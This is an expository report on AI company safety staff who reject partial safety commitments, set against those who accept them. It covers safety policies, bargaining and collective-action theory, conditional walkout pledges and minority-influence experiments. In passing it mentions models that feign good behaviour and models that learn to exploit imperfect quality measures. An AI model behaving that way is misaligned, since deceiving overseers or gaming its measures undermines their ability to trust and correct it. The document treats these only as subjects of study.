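# Staff Who Refuse Incremental Safety Commitments Inside AI Companies

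## The disagreement and who has the power to settle it

Some employees of companies that develop advanced AI believe their employer must meet certain safety conditions before it trains or releases more capable models, and they won't accept a partial commitment instead. Colleagues with the same worries accept the partial commitment and try to build on it. The two groups argue with each other and with the executives and directors who make the decision. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all had some version of this argument.

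Suppose a company offers its safety staff a new policy. It will publish regular reports on the dangers of its models, but it will not promise to stop training if its safeguards fall short. Two safety researchers read the draft, and both think future models could kill a great many people. One accepts the offer. She reasons that the company publishes nothing now, that journalists and regulators could quote a report once it exists, and that next year's version may let outsiders check the work. Her colleague rejects it. He thinks the company could announce that the danger is too great and keep training anyway, and that his approval would make this look responsible. He won't trade away the promise to stop, because he thinks it is the part that would matter if the safeguards failed.

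Anthropic's current policy is close to this offer. The company publishes Risk Reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which links the capabilities of its models to required safeguards. In 2026 it gave up an earlier promise to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing the company's board, the power to request outside review of the reports and to approve the reviewers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a section on external review. The researcher who accepted would count that as progress. Her colleague would reply that a report does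 not stop the company from proceeding, however well it is reviewed.

His safety condition is a non-negotiable standard, meaning that its holders will not trade it for other gains or accept a weaker version. She has accepted an incremental commitment, which is a partial or revisable promise taken as a step towards stronger ones. People who work this way are incrementalists. If he and others agree to reject anything short of the standard, they form a refusing faction, but one employee who holds firm alone does not count as a faction.

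### Same alarm, different tactics

People who favor incremental safety commitments can be as worried about AI as those who refuse them. Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea behind company safety policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argued that releasing such policies early and revising them may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. Yet when the interviewer Rob Wiblin asked him how well humanity was handling AI, he rated it "pretty close to a 0" on a scale of 0 to 10.

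Bagiński and Buteau (2025), in *Safety researchers should take public stance*, shared a similar alarm but reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that a worried person who joins an AI company finds reason to continue at every point, while her freedom to act shrinks. In their view, she ends up pressing for small changes that a company in a race can make and still compete, while her presence makes the company look responsible. They wanted such people to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on dangerous superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to the present race.

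Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that he would not do it. He thought a ban was politically unachievable, and he expected public statements to either go unnoticed or annoy the senior people whose decisions he hoped to influence. He thought an internal memo was a better way to change minds. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing for a global stop, replied that policymakers look to the companies' own researchers for signs of danger and misread their silence. He also doubted that a company which punished a researcher for mentioning a widely shared worry would listen to her in private. Both men relied on experience and conjecture, and they disagreed mainly about whether speaking plainly in public reduces a researcher's influence inside the company, and whether that influence is worth much.

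### Strict demands, strict tactics, strict conduct

A colleague who is called uncompromising may be strict in his demands, his tactics or his own conduct. He may demand a halt to all training until safeguards pass a test. He may turn down every partial offer or threaten to go to the press. Or he may hold himself to a strict rule and leave everyone else to decide for themselves. Bagiński and Buteau were strict in their demand but lenient about conduct. They wanted a ban, but they accepted that someone might work at a company, and even race to win, while openly supporting a stop for everyone.

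Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, is almost the reverse case. In an online discussion, he proposed that safety staff at AI companies pledge not to work on capabilities, meaning making models more powerful. They would take on a project, even one described as safety work, only if they judged its overall effect to be good, and they would resist being swayed by promotion or colleagues' respect. He later added a promise to stay in touch with people outside the companies whose views on safety they respected.

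Gao said that he had never "officially" pledged anything but had worked within roughly these limits for all five years he had been at OpenAI. Those limits would have ruled out directly improving reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and working on the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. He had had many opportunities to do such work but had never done it. The closest he came was research on how a model trained against an imperfect measure of quality learns to exploit the measure, and he had aimed it at understanding the failure rather than improving RLHF.

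This is Gao's own account of his career, and it describes a rule about his own work. The pledge contains no condition on OpenAI, no request that anyone reject a company policy and no clause about leaving. Its central test is also a matter of judgement; Gao said he wanted to nudge people to think hard about which safety work does good. His public demand was milder than his conduct. Under Bagiński and Buteau's post, he wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Nanda called the statement reasonable and much weaker than a call for a ban, since even someone who thought companies should in practice keep racing could agree with it.

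Other participants criticized the pledge from opposite sides. One thought that safety staff at large AI companies advance capabilities whatever they do, and so should quit. Another pointed out that RLHF served both safety and capabilities, expected the same of future safety techniques, and concluded that anyone who avoids capabilities work must also give up safety work.

Refusal comes in degrees. An employee can refuse to endorse a policy, which leaves it in place with one fewer supporter. She can refuse certain work, as Gao does, and the company then has to find someone else to do it. Or she can quit, which withdraws all her labour and ends her say in later meetings. Some options fall between these. A May 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, would have researchers stop capability work for some months by taking a sabbatical or unpaid leave, by walking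 out against company policy, or by coming to work and agreeing to work only on safety.

A standard can also depend on what rivals do. "No training without adequate safeguards" may bind one company regardless of what others do, or only if the others stop too. One Anthropic employee, commenting on Bagiński and Buteau's post, said that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course. He worked on capabilities anyway because he wanted Anthropic in particular to have more influence, but said he would probably quit if he thought large fractions of staff at other companies felt as he did. The 2026 proposal turns that reasoning into a conditional pledge, which binds employees only if a minimum number from each leading company make it. Until that condition is met, someone with such a standard may do the same work as a colleague who has none.

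### If-then commitments

Companies use safety policies to try to settle the argument before danger arises. Most of these policies use if-then commitments, which Karnofsky explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and, where necessary, delay release or further development until it does.

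His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "tripwire" is a model's ability to coach a malicious person until he has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model reaches the tripwire, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice. The developer must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even store the model.

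Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about timing can both sign an if-then commitment. Someone who expects the capability soon also expects serious safeguards soon, while a sceptic expects to pay for little beyond some testing. That suits an incrementalist, but a refuser can use the same format. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that feigns good behaviour, and argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them. It concludes that companies should pause, since nobody knows which safeguards would suffice. The argument is weakened because the triggers were chosen after models' later behaviour was known. Still, anyone who puts the stopping point in the future has to explain why it will not move again when models reach it.

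Much also depends on measurement, and nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give novices a model and see whether they could build and release a weapon. Developers instead run easier tests and leave a margin for error. Someone then has to judge whether the results are close enough to the tripwire and whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Who decides

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The count includes a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

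At most of these companies, an executive makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. The chief executive or a delegate also decides whether to accept any remaining risk. Executive officers make the final decision at Microsoft, the chief scientist does at Cohere by delegation from the chief executive, and the board or its risk committee does at Naver. GovAI noted that Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in one case, when the company justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk, which is the danger its own model adds to what others already create. NVIDIA comes closest to giving specialists real power, since its policy provides for separate risk teams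 with authority to intervene in development timelines and launches.

Ordinary employees have more limited rights. Depending on the company, they can report a breach of the policy, sometimes anonymously, or ask for a summary of test results. None of the accountability clauses that METR collected gives them a vote. The wording of a commitment's condition can matter as much as who judges whether it has been met. For example, Google DeepMind may treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, which could let it adopt a rival's low standard.

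Much happens below the level these formal rules cover. Research leads choose training techniques and assign staff. Nanda described large companies as bureaucracies in which technical teams, security staff, policy staff and senior executives can become disconnected unless someone at the top pays attention. A safety researcher may persuade one of those groups to adopt a safer method without meeting the chief executive, and incrementalists put much of their hope in this kind of persuasion. But the decision to stop a training run belongs to leadership.

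### What binds staff

Employees without a vote have to rely on leverage, which is the trouble they can credibly cause leadership by leaving, refusing work or speaking publicly. Unvested equity weakens that leverage, because AI companies pay partly in equity that vests over time and an employee who leaves early gives up shares she has not yet earned. At OpenAI, departing staff who would not sign a non-disparagement agreement also risked losing their vested equity, until the company dropped those terms in 2024. Anthropic, in the 2025 policy that METR quoted, committed not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage anyone from raising safety concerns in public. Separate confidentiality duties can still cover the technical detail that would make a warning persuasive.

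Immigration law constrains some people more than money does. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* points out that a researcher on an H-1B work visa who loses her job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. It quotes an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied abroad, though some of those people now have permanent residence or citizenship. Others lack the savings to go months without pay.

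Milder pressures also discourage employees from speaking out. Nanda expected that an employee who called the whole industry reckless on podcasts would probably lose permission to speak to the media, and might risk dismissal only if they continued after being told to stop. A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, though in hindsight he often couldn't name anything concrete he had been right to fear. The pressure varies between companies. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium said he aired such views internally with little social penalty.

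Leverage also depends on how easily the company can replace the people who leave. Soares thought policymakers would take notice if all alignment researchers, the staff who work on making models behave as intended, resigned together and gave the race as their reason. Nanda doubted it. Many other employees train models to follow instructions or to stop cheating on tasks, and a company could present them to policymakers as its alignment researchers.

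### What would count as a faction

Staff who share an opinion form a refusing faction only if they know of one another, agree on a standard and act on that agreement when a partial offer arrives. Good evidence would be a joint letter that states a condition and what the signatories will do if leadership refuses it, messages in which staff agree on that condition beforehand, or several people turning down the same offer for the same stated reason. The strongest evidence would be a member rejecting a concession she would have accepted on her own.

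A run of resignations over several months is weaker evidence, since people may leave for separate reasons and learn of each other's departures from the news. An open letter that commits its signatories to nothing is also weaker evidence. The replies to Bagiński and Buteau are weaker still. Some of the employees who replied backed a global ban or pause, while one at OpenAI opposed a pause, supported only a pre-emptive ban on dangerous superintelligence and felt good about speeding up capabilities. Nanda said that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands across the companies, would publicly ask for all the companies to be shut down, including their own. Soares agreed that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought that 12 respected people inside a single company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Both were guessing, since nobody had counted. The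 conditional pledge would produce a count, with verified employment and a public tally for each company, but in May 2026 it was still a proposal without an organiser.

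## What bargaining and collective-action theory predicts

Economists and political scientists have long modelled how people who depend on an organisation deal with those who run it. The models simplify a company drastically, but they specify exactly when a threat to leave should work and explain why people who share a goal may fail to act on it.

The basic terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organisation gets worse, a member can leave (exit) or stay and press for improvement (voice). A person can exit alone, as a parent does when she moves her child to a private school, but voice usually requires several people because an organisation can easily ignore one complaint. Hirschman used "loyalty" for the attachment that keeps some people inside and arguing when they could have left.

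### When a threat to leave works

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned these ideas into a game between a citizen and a government, which can also describe staff and leadership. The game starts after leadership has taken away something staff valued, such as a promise to pause training. The thing taken is worth 1 to either side. Staff can leave, stay silent or protest. If they protest, leadership either gives back what it took or ignores them. If leadership ignores them, staff choose between leaving and staying.

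The last three numbers in the game are E, c and L. E is what leaving is worth to staff, compared with staying under the new terms without protest. It is negative for people who would lose more by leaving than by putting up with the change. The burden of protesting is c, which covers the effort and any damage to a career. L is what keeping these staff is worth to leadership.

| What happens | Staff get | Leadership gets |
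|---|---|---|
| Staff leave at once | E | 1 |
| Staff stay silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| Staff protest and leadership gives in | 1 − c | L |
| Staff protest, leadership ignores them, staff leave | E − c | 1 |
| Staff protest, leadership ignores them, staff stay | −c | 1 + L |

Both sides look ahead, so solving the game starts with the last decision. Suppose E is 0.3, c is 0.2 and L is 1.5. If leadership ignored a protest, staff would leave, because after subtracting the cost of protesting they would get 0.1 from leaving and −0.2 from staying. Leadership can foresee this, so it gives in, which brings it 1.5 rather than the 1 it would get from ignoring the protest. Staff therefore protest, because they can expect 0.8 from protesting, 0.3 from leaving at once and 0 from staying silent.

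Now suppose leadership needs these people less, and L is only 0.4. Staff would still leave if leadership ignored their protest, but leadership would ignore it anyway, because it gets 1 by keeping what it took and only 0.4 by giving in. Staff would get 0.1 by protesting and then leaving, and 0.3 by leaving right away, so they leave without protesting.

In a third case L is 1.5, so leadership needs the staff as much as it did in the first case, but E is −0.5, perhaps because the staff would lose visas and unvested shares by leaving. If leadership ignored a protest, the staff would stay, since −0.2 is better than −0.7. Leadership would therefore ignore a protest, because it gets 2.5 that way and only 1.5 by giving in. Staff would lose 0.2 by protesting and gain nothing, and they would lose 0.5 by leaving, so they say nothing.

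Protest works only if staff would really leave (E is above 0) and leadership needs them more than it wants what it took (L is above 1). Clark and colleagues stress that the first condition isn't enough alone, although writers on bargaining often treat a good outside option as power in itself. Staff must also find protest worth the effort. A researcher with a rival offer worth 0.9 leaves at once, even if leadership would have given in, because winning would bring her only 0.8. A company can therefore lose the people it most needs without hearing from them what would have kept them.

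The game describes a tax better than a safety promise, because a tax moves the same sum from one party to the other, while a promise to stop training could cost a company far more than it is worth to any employee. In general, leadership gives in when keeping the staff is worth more than the concession would cost. The same employees might therefore get a promise to publish reports but fail to get one to halt a model while rivals carry on.

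Beliefs about danger also change the value of leaving. Someone who thinks her work puts lives at risk may prefer to quit even at a large financial loss, which makes her threat to quit credible. An incrementalist on the same pay, who thinks her presence prevents worse decisions, has more reason to stay, and her threat is weaker if leadership knows that.

### What silence can hide

Clark and colleagues also add an earlier move, in which the government decides whether to take anything from its citizens. If it depends on citizens who could leave, it takes nothing from them, so the people with the most power seldom need to protest. Public disputes at AI companies are therefore a skewed sample. If a company drops a plan because its best researchers would have quit, journalists may have no dispute to report.

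In this model, open conflict occurs only when at least one side lacks information, and that tends to favour staff. Suppose L is 1.5 and leadership can't tell whether the protesters would leave. Giving in brings 1.5. Ignoring them brings 1 if they leave and 2.5 if they stay, so giving in is the better choice once leadership puts the chance of a walkout above two in three. At that point even people who would never leave can protest and win, so it helps them to hide what keeps them in the job, such as a mortgage or a visa. Leadership doesn't benefit in the same way when staff lack information, because staff who underestimate how much the company needs them may simply leave.

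Silence suggests to an outsider that staff lack a good way out, but it doesn't show whether leadership could do without them. Clark and colleagues give the example of East Germany, where the government depended on its citizens even though it had looked stable and they had seemed loyal for decades. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way to leave, and many of them were soon protesting in the streets.

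Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects that the game leaves out half of Hirschman's idea. He agrees that people who can leave easily have power, but argues that people who can't leave can have it too, because they have a strong reason to organise. He borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator considers multiplying the price of water by five. Nobody can do without water, so people who would have put up with other hardships may join a revolt. People who can't easily leave also tend to know one another for longer, which makes organising easier. Schoppa therefore expects leaders to respond when leaving is very easy or nearly impossible. In between, people can't leave easily but aren't desperate enough to organise.

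He also points out that protest conveys information. In the basic game, leadership already knows everything relevant, so nothing staff say could change its view of its own interests. A real ruler may not know how much hardship a policy causes and may retreat at the first sign of unrest. This matters for safety staff, who may know of a danger that executives have missed and would want to avoid. Neel Nanda's preference for internal memos over public statements makes sense only if this kind of persuasion works.

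Schoppa based his curves on argument, not measurements, and called for experiments and field studies to test them. His argument also applies imperfectly to companies. Governments rarely expel citizens for complaining, but an employer can dismiss an organiser, and she alone then bears the difficulty of leaving. Many AI researchers probably fall in Schoppa's weak middle zone, since they would lose shares and colleagues by leaving but other companies would hire them.

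### Giving up the freedom to compromise

In the game by Clark and colleagues, leadership returns either everything it took or nothing, so a refuser and an incrementalist would behave alike. They would behave differently once leadership could return a fraction of what it took.

In the first case, E is 0.3 and L is 1.5. We can ignore the burden of protest because staff have already borne it. Staff prefer any fraction above 0.3 to leaving, and leadership would rather return the whole thing than lose them. Every deal between 0.3 and 1 is therefore better for both sides than a walkout, and the numbers don't determine which one they will choose. But if leadership can make one final offer, and knows that staff will take anything better than leaving, it will offer slightly more than 0.3.

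The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that a bargainer can escape this by first binding herself, since "to burn bridges behind one may suffice to undo an opponent". He recalled seeing the same tactic in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. If staff make themselves unable to accept less than 1, leadership must either return everything or lose them. Returning everything is worth 1.5 to leadership and losing them is worth 1, so it gives way. Staff end up with about 0.7 more than if they had remained free to settle.

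An employee might bind herself by announcing exactly what would make her resign, so that staying after that happened would ruin her reputation. A sincere non-negotiable standard can have the same effect even if she never announces a penalty, provided leadership knows about it and believes she means it.

Refusal does worse when the company needs its staff less. If L is 0.4, leadership will return at most 0.4, because it would rather let staff go than return more. Incrementalists could still accept a deal between 0.3 and 0.4. Refusers who insist on 1 get nothing back and leave with 0.3, missing that small gain. Staff may not know whether leadership depends on them enough for insisting on 1 to work.

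Schelling's tactic also fails if leadership doubts the threat. An employee who said she would quit if her company started racing its rivals, but stayed when it did, will find it hard to convince leadership the next time. Leadership may then refuse her demand even if she really would quit over it.

Leadership may also bind itself, for example by promising investors a release date. Suppose each side tries to commit itself and each attempt succeeds independently 70% of the time. Both sides will be locked in 49% of the time, and staff will leave even though several deals would have been better for everyone. A modest demand lowers this risk, because executives have no reason to accept a demand that would harm them as much as a walkout.

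With more than two parties, the rule for reaching agreement matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyses a game in which players can declare beforehand that they will reject any proposal below a threshold they choose. If everyone must agree, a wasteful outcome is always possible, and an efficient one is possible only when the declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. If a majority or a larger fixed share can decide, no equilibrium is wasteful. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player gains by changing alone.

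Bargaining theory suggests that a lone refuser inside a company can block very little, because leadership doesn't need every employee's consent. The danger of deadlock is greater inside the staff group. If its members agree to accept no offer until all of them are satisfied, each one has a veto. Leadership has an easier task if a majority can accept for the whole group, because it then needs to win over only the members who are easiest to satisfy.

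### How refusers change the position of moderates

Refusers affect what their more moderate colleagues can get, even when the two groups never coordinate. Scholars of social movements call this a radical flank effect. It can help or hurt the moderates, and experiments have found both effects.

Suppose incrementalists ask for outside review of safety tests, and executives think this excessive. Then a second group threatens to resign unless the company halts all training. Outside review now looks modest by comparison. The threat also makes it riskier for executives to offer nothing, because undecided colleagues might join the walkout if the incrementalists get no agreement.

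The same threat can discredit the moderates. An executive who cannot tell the groups apart may suspect that everyone who asks for outside review really wants to shut the company down. He may then invite fewer safety staff to meetings or stop sharing test results with them. Managers who had supported the modest request may drop it to avoid being associated with the people threatening to resign.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on two things. The first is whether leadership can see a real difference between the groups. A moderate who publicly criticises the walkout may make that difference clearer, but she also weakens the walkout, and with it the pressure that made her own request attractive. The second is whether a deal with the moderates would end the dispute. If the refusers would leave anyway, and the company can't function without them, agreeing to outside review does nothing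 to solve leadership's immediate problem.

### Waiting for others to move

All of these arguments treat staff as a group that can act together. Clark and colleagues say they assume people have already solved the problem of organising, and add that solving it would still not guarantee influence. The problem is serious in a company because a safer policy would benefit every worried employee, including those who stayed quiet while others risked their jobs.

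The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in the 1970s how small differences between people can decide whether a crowd acts. In his account, each person has a threshold, meaning the number of others who must act before she will. Suppose that among 100 employees, one would speak out alone, another needs one companion, another needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first person speaks, the second joins her, then the third, until everyone has spoken. If the employee who needed one companion needs two instead, the first speaks alone and nobody follows, even though the two groups would look almost identical in an opinion survey.

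People may also hide their thresholds. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view one doesn't hold because of social pressure. An employee who is privately alarmed hears colleagues sound calm and concludes that she is unusual, while her own calm manner misleads them. Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions, including East Germany's, surprise even the people who take part in them. His account is compatible with the open-border explanation, since a new way out could have led the first few people to reveal what many already thought.

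Nate Soares guesses that 12 respected people could embolden their colleagues. That would work only if enough of those colleagues were willing to speak up once about 12 others had. If a hundred colleagues each needed 20 others to speak up first, they would all stay silent.

Schoppa describes two ways a group can tip into action. A sudden shock can make many people expect others to join, and well-connected individuals can make joining the obvious thing to do. In an AI company, the shock might be a broken promise. A growing list of signatures can have a similar effect because each one makes it safer for the next person to sign, as with the letter most of OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023.

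### A pledge with a trigger

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge that would spare people the risk of going first, since nobody would have to stop work until enough colleagues and rivals' employees had signed. The proposal doesn't specify how many signatures it would need at each company or how long the stoppage would last. It is partly inspired by synthetic biologists who agreed to halt research towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that make up natural ones.

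The first step would be a survey asking employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and what stops them. If enough people were willing, a secure website would collect signatures under real names. It would keep the names confidential until the pledge took effect but publish a running count for each company, with the company's name disguised. Employees could see how close the pledge was to taking effect and make plans. Outsiders could see how many people were willing to make a personal sacrifice, which is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on an ordinary open letter.

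Because the condition applies to each company separately, a large total may not be enough. The proposal's example of a public count has 27 signatories at one company, 98 at a second and 125 at a third. If N were 50, all 250 people would keep working because the first company had fewer than 50 signatories. The proposed companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well as lose their jobs, and the proposal leaves open whether Western employees would sign if it excluded the Chinese companies.

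The website would also have to confirm where each person worked without alerting the employer, and every way of verifying a work email address carries some risk, according to the proposal. The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a partner such as a university. People who changed jobs would have to withdraw their names, so a company's count could fall just when the pledge was close to being triggered.

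Once the trigger was reached, the pledge would have the credibility problem Schelling described. The signatories' names would become public, and breaking the promise would be embarrassing, but the proposal describes no penalty for staying at work. A signatory who saw others hesitate on the first morning might hesitate too.

A walkout would also have to slow AI development. One commenter argued that if progress depends mainly on computing power and data, researchers may be able to do little to slow it. In the game, L would then be low however many people signed. The proposal's author replied that companies were still thought to need their researchers, but agreed that time might be running out for a walkout to have a major effect. The commenter also estimated that companies he considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need help from xAI's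 staff.

According to the proposal, a pledge that few people signed would still be useful, because campaigners could cite it as evidence that researchers will not restrain the industry and that governments must. But the count could also be low because alarmed employees feared a leak or thought the pledge would achieve nothing.

### A concession that splits the signatories

Leadership can defeat a conditional pledge by offering a concession that satisfies only some of its supporters. Suppose 100 employees at one company would sign a pledge to stop work unless the company restored its promise to pause, and the pledge takes effect only if 60 people sign. Before anyone signs, leadership offers outside review of its safety reports. Fifty employees think this is good enough and don't sign. The other 50 still insist on the promise to pause, but they are ten signatures short, so nobody stops work.

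Leadership had to satisfy only 41 people, since that would have left 59. It could design the offer for those who were easiest to satisfy and ignore how strongly the rest felt. With the offer, it might give up only a small part of what it would have given up with the pause.

Refusers would see this as a betrayal, while incrementalists could fairly say that they had won outside review. Both groups contributed to the result. Leadership made the offer because 100 people might have stopped work, and the incrementalists were willing to accept it. If leadership later weakened the review, reviving the pledge would require at least ten of those who dropped out to return, and by then each group would have learned how the other behaves under pressure.

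The group could try to prevent the split by lowering the trigger to 50, so the refusers could act alone. But a walkout by 50 people threatens the company less than one by 60, and some might not join so small a group. Members could also promise beforehand to reject partial offers. That would turn the incrementalists into refusers for as long as the promise held, so those who thought a partial offer worth having would have good reason not to promise. Alternatively, members could agree on the smallest acceptable concession before leadership makes an offer. The 50 incrementalists could then bargain as a bloc and demand more than outside review, since leadership needs 41 of them.

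### The case for and against a union

In an online discussion, the person who suggested unionising AI safety staff also gave several reasons to doubt that it would work. American law requires employers to bargain with a union over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, but generally not over business strategy or corporate governance. A rule about when to stop training would be hard to present as a condition of employment. The law also gives supervisors no right to unionise, which could rule out many research team leaders.

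Striking is also risky. An American employer can permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands, but not those who strike over unfair labour practices. Employees with visas or large holdings of unvested shares have even more to lose. One participant in the discussion pointed out that people who resign lose whatever bargaining power they had.

Others thought these obstacles were smaller than they looked. A team leader counts as a supervisor only if she has certain kinds of authority, such as hiring, firing or directing others with independent judgement. A union contract could protect members against dismissal without cause, let their shares keep vesting during a strike and provide help with immigration. The person who had raised the doubts later said an outside commentator had made him think a union was possible. Another participant weakly favoured banning unions on principle,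 because workers who bargain together are fixing a price as colluding companies do. That objection applies better to a dispute over pay than to one over safety, where employees would be trying to prevent harm to third parties.

The discussion also produced an alternative that needs no union. Employees would sign a common agreement to resign if their company crossed a stated line, and a third party would keep their names confidential while telling the employer how many had signed. Choosing the line would be hard. Few people would give up a fortune over a minor breach, so leadership would not believe a threat tied to one. If the line were set at a catastrophe, the resignations might come too late to help. Leadership would also have a strong incentive to look for loopholes, and the third party would have to judge whether a new practice crossed the line.

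### Who remains

Hirschman worried that the people who leave first may be those who would have complained most effectively. Schoppa notes that officials at a failing school may welcome the quiet when dissatisfied parents take their children elsewhere. A company whose strictest safety staff resign may likewise find its next decision easier, even if the resignations embarrass it in public.

Granovetter's model shows how sharp this effect could be. In the earlier example of 100 employees with thresholds from 0 to 99, everyone speaks if nobody resigns. If the five most willing to speak resign, the most willing person left needs five others to speak before she does. Nobody goes first, so all 95 stay silent, although none of them has changed her mind.

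Departures can also strengthen those who stay. If the company cannot replace the people it lost, it needs the remaining safety staff more, so L rises for them. A resignation with a public explanation may also encourage others. New recruits could strengthen or weaken the remaining staff, depending on whether the company's reputation attracts worried people or puts them off.

Companies already hold information that could test some of these claims. The game by Clark and colleagues implies that employees should become readier to object or leave once their shares vest or they gain permanent residence, and that leadership should yield mainly to those who are hard to replace. Schoppa's account implies less protest among people who find it moderately hard to leave, and more organised protest among those who find it hardest. A researcher could compare the two using vesting dates, visa status and records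 of internal objections, but would have to separate leaving for a rival from leaving the industry, and a private memo from a public letter. *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), a review of research on Hirschman's framework, described the results up to then as "somewhat disappointing" and attributed this to a failure to draw such distinctions.

The theory of splits also predicts that partial offers will arrive as a pledge or petition nears the number of supporters it needs, and that they will suit the supporters who are easiest to satisfy. Researchers could test this with dated drafts and signature counts. Thresholds are much harder to test, because an employee may not know her own until colleagues begin to act. The radical flank effect can explain either a moderate's success or her failure after the fact, so a researcher testing it would have to predict beforehand which will occur.

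## Experiments on uncompromising minorities

Bargaining models take people's wishes as given, but a refuser may also change what her colleagues think. Psychologists have studied how this happens since the late 1960s, usually by planting a few people in a group of strangers and having them refuse to change their position. The strangers had no careers at stake, but the experimenters could change one feature of the minority and keep everything else the same, which is very hard to do in a real company.

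### Calling blue slides green

In 1969, Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux published the experiment that started the field. They put two actors among four genuine participants, after a colour test had shown that everyone had normal vision. The six then named the colours of a series of blue slides that differed only in brightness. In some groups the actors called every slide green, and in others they called two-thirds of the slides green and the rest blue. tutor2u's *Minority Influence*, a page for psychology students, reports a sample of 172 women and 36 slides.

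*Minority Influence*, a handbook chapter (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016), reports that when the two actors never wavered, only 8.42% of the participants' answers were green, though this was well above the 0.25% in a control group without actors. When the actors wavered, the figure was 1.25%, not statistically different from the control group. Afterwards, each participant judged a range of colours alone, from clear blue to clear green. Those who had sat with the consistent actors began to say green earlier than the control group, which Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) cited as evidence of influence on private as well as public responses.

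In 1976 Moscovici and Lage added groups in which four actors outnumbered two participants. Participants answered green 10.07% of the time with two consistent actors, 40.16% with four consistent actors, and 12.07% with four who wavered. An inconsistent majority therefore had about as much influence on these answers as a consistent minority. But only the consistent minority changed people's later private judgements, an effect Moscovici called conversion. He thought that people facing a majority worry about how they stand with the group, whereas a minority that won't back down makes them examine the question.

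Moscovici's most striking evidence for conversion has not held up well. People see a yellow-orange afterimage after staring at blue and a red-purple one after staring at green. He and Personnaz had an actor call blue slides green. They reported that participants' afterimages moved towards red-purple when participants believed the actor spoke for a minority, but not a majority. Two other teams repeated the procedure. One found the same shift with a majority, and the other found it only among participants who suspected a trick. Robin Martin later noticed that the original slide let through a good deal of green light. When he used a pure blue slide, the afterimages moved the other way. Apparently, a strange answer made people look harder at the slide, whether it came from a minority or a majority.

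That is still useful to a refuser if the evidence supports her. If she keeps objecting to a launch, colleagues may reread the test results and find the danger she described, or find that she exaggerated it. Charlan Nemeth and Joel Wachtler showed that even a mistaken minority can improve other people's work. They asked groups of six to find a figure hidden inside more complicated drawings. In some groups two actors gave an unusual answer, and in others four actors gave the same answer. People in the groups with two actors found more correct drawings that nobody had mentioned, whether or not the actors were right.

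In 1994 Wendy Wood and four co-authors combined the results of 97 experiments on minority influence. As Butera and colleagues summarise it, minorities changed private answers and indirect ones (answers to related questions the minority never raised) more than public ones. This fits Moscovici's theory, but the finding that majorities also changed private answers does not. In a 2003 study of how people define drugs, participants still showed a minority's influence ten days later.

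If this pattern holds at work, a colleague who rejects a refuser's demand in a meeting may later support a related safety measure without crediting her. Leadership would not see her influence in a show of hands, and she might not see it either.

### Consistency and rigidity

A consistent minority holds the same position over time, for a reason that others can recognise. A rigid minority also refuses to compromise on any point or soften its arguments. Moscovici's actors were both consistent and rigid, so his results can't separate the effects of the two.

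In 1974, Nemeth and two colleagues tested consistency separately from repetition. They mixed bright and dim blue slides and let people name more than one colour. Some actors said green every time. Others said green for the bright slides and green-blue for the dim ones, or the reverse. The actors who followed a pattern seemed more confident and won more green answers from the participants than those who always said green. An employee who opposes every launch resembles the actors who always said green. An employee who approves models that pass a stated test and opposes those that fail is just as strict, but her colleagues can see that she responds to the facts.

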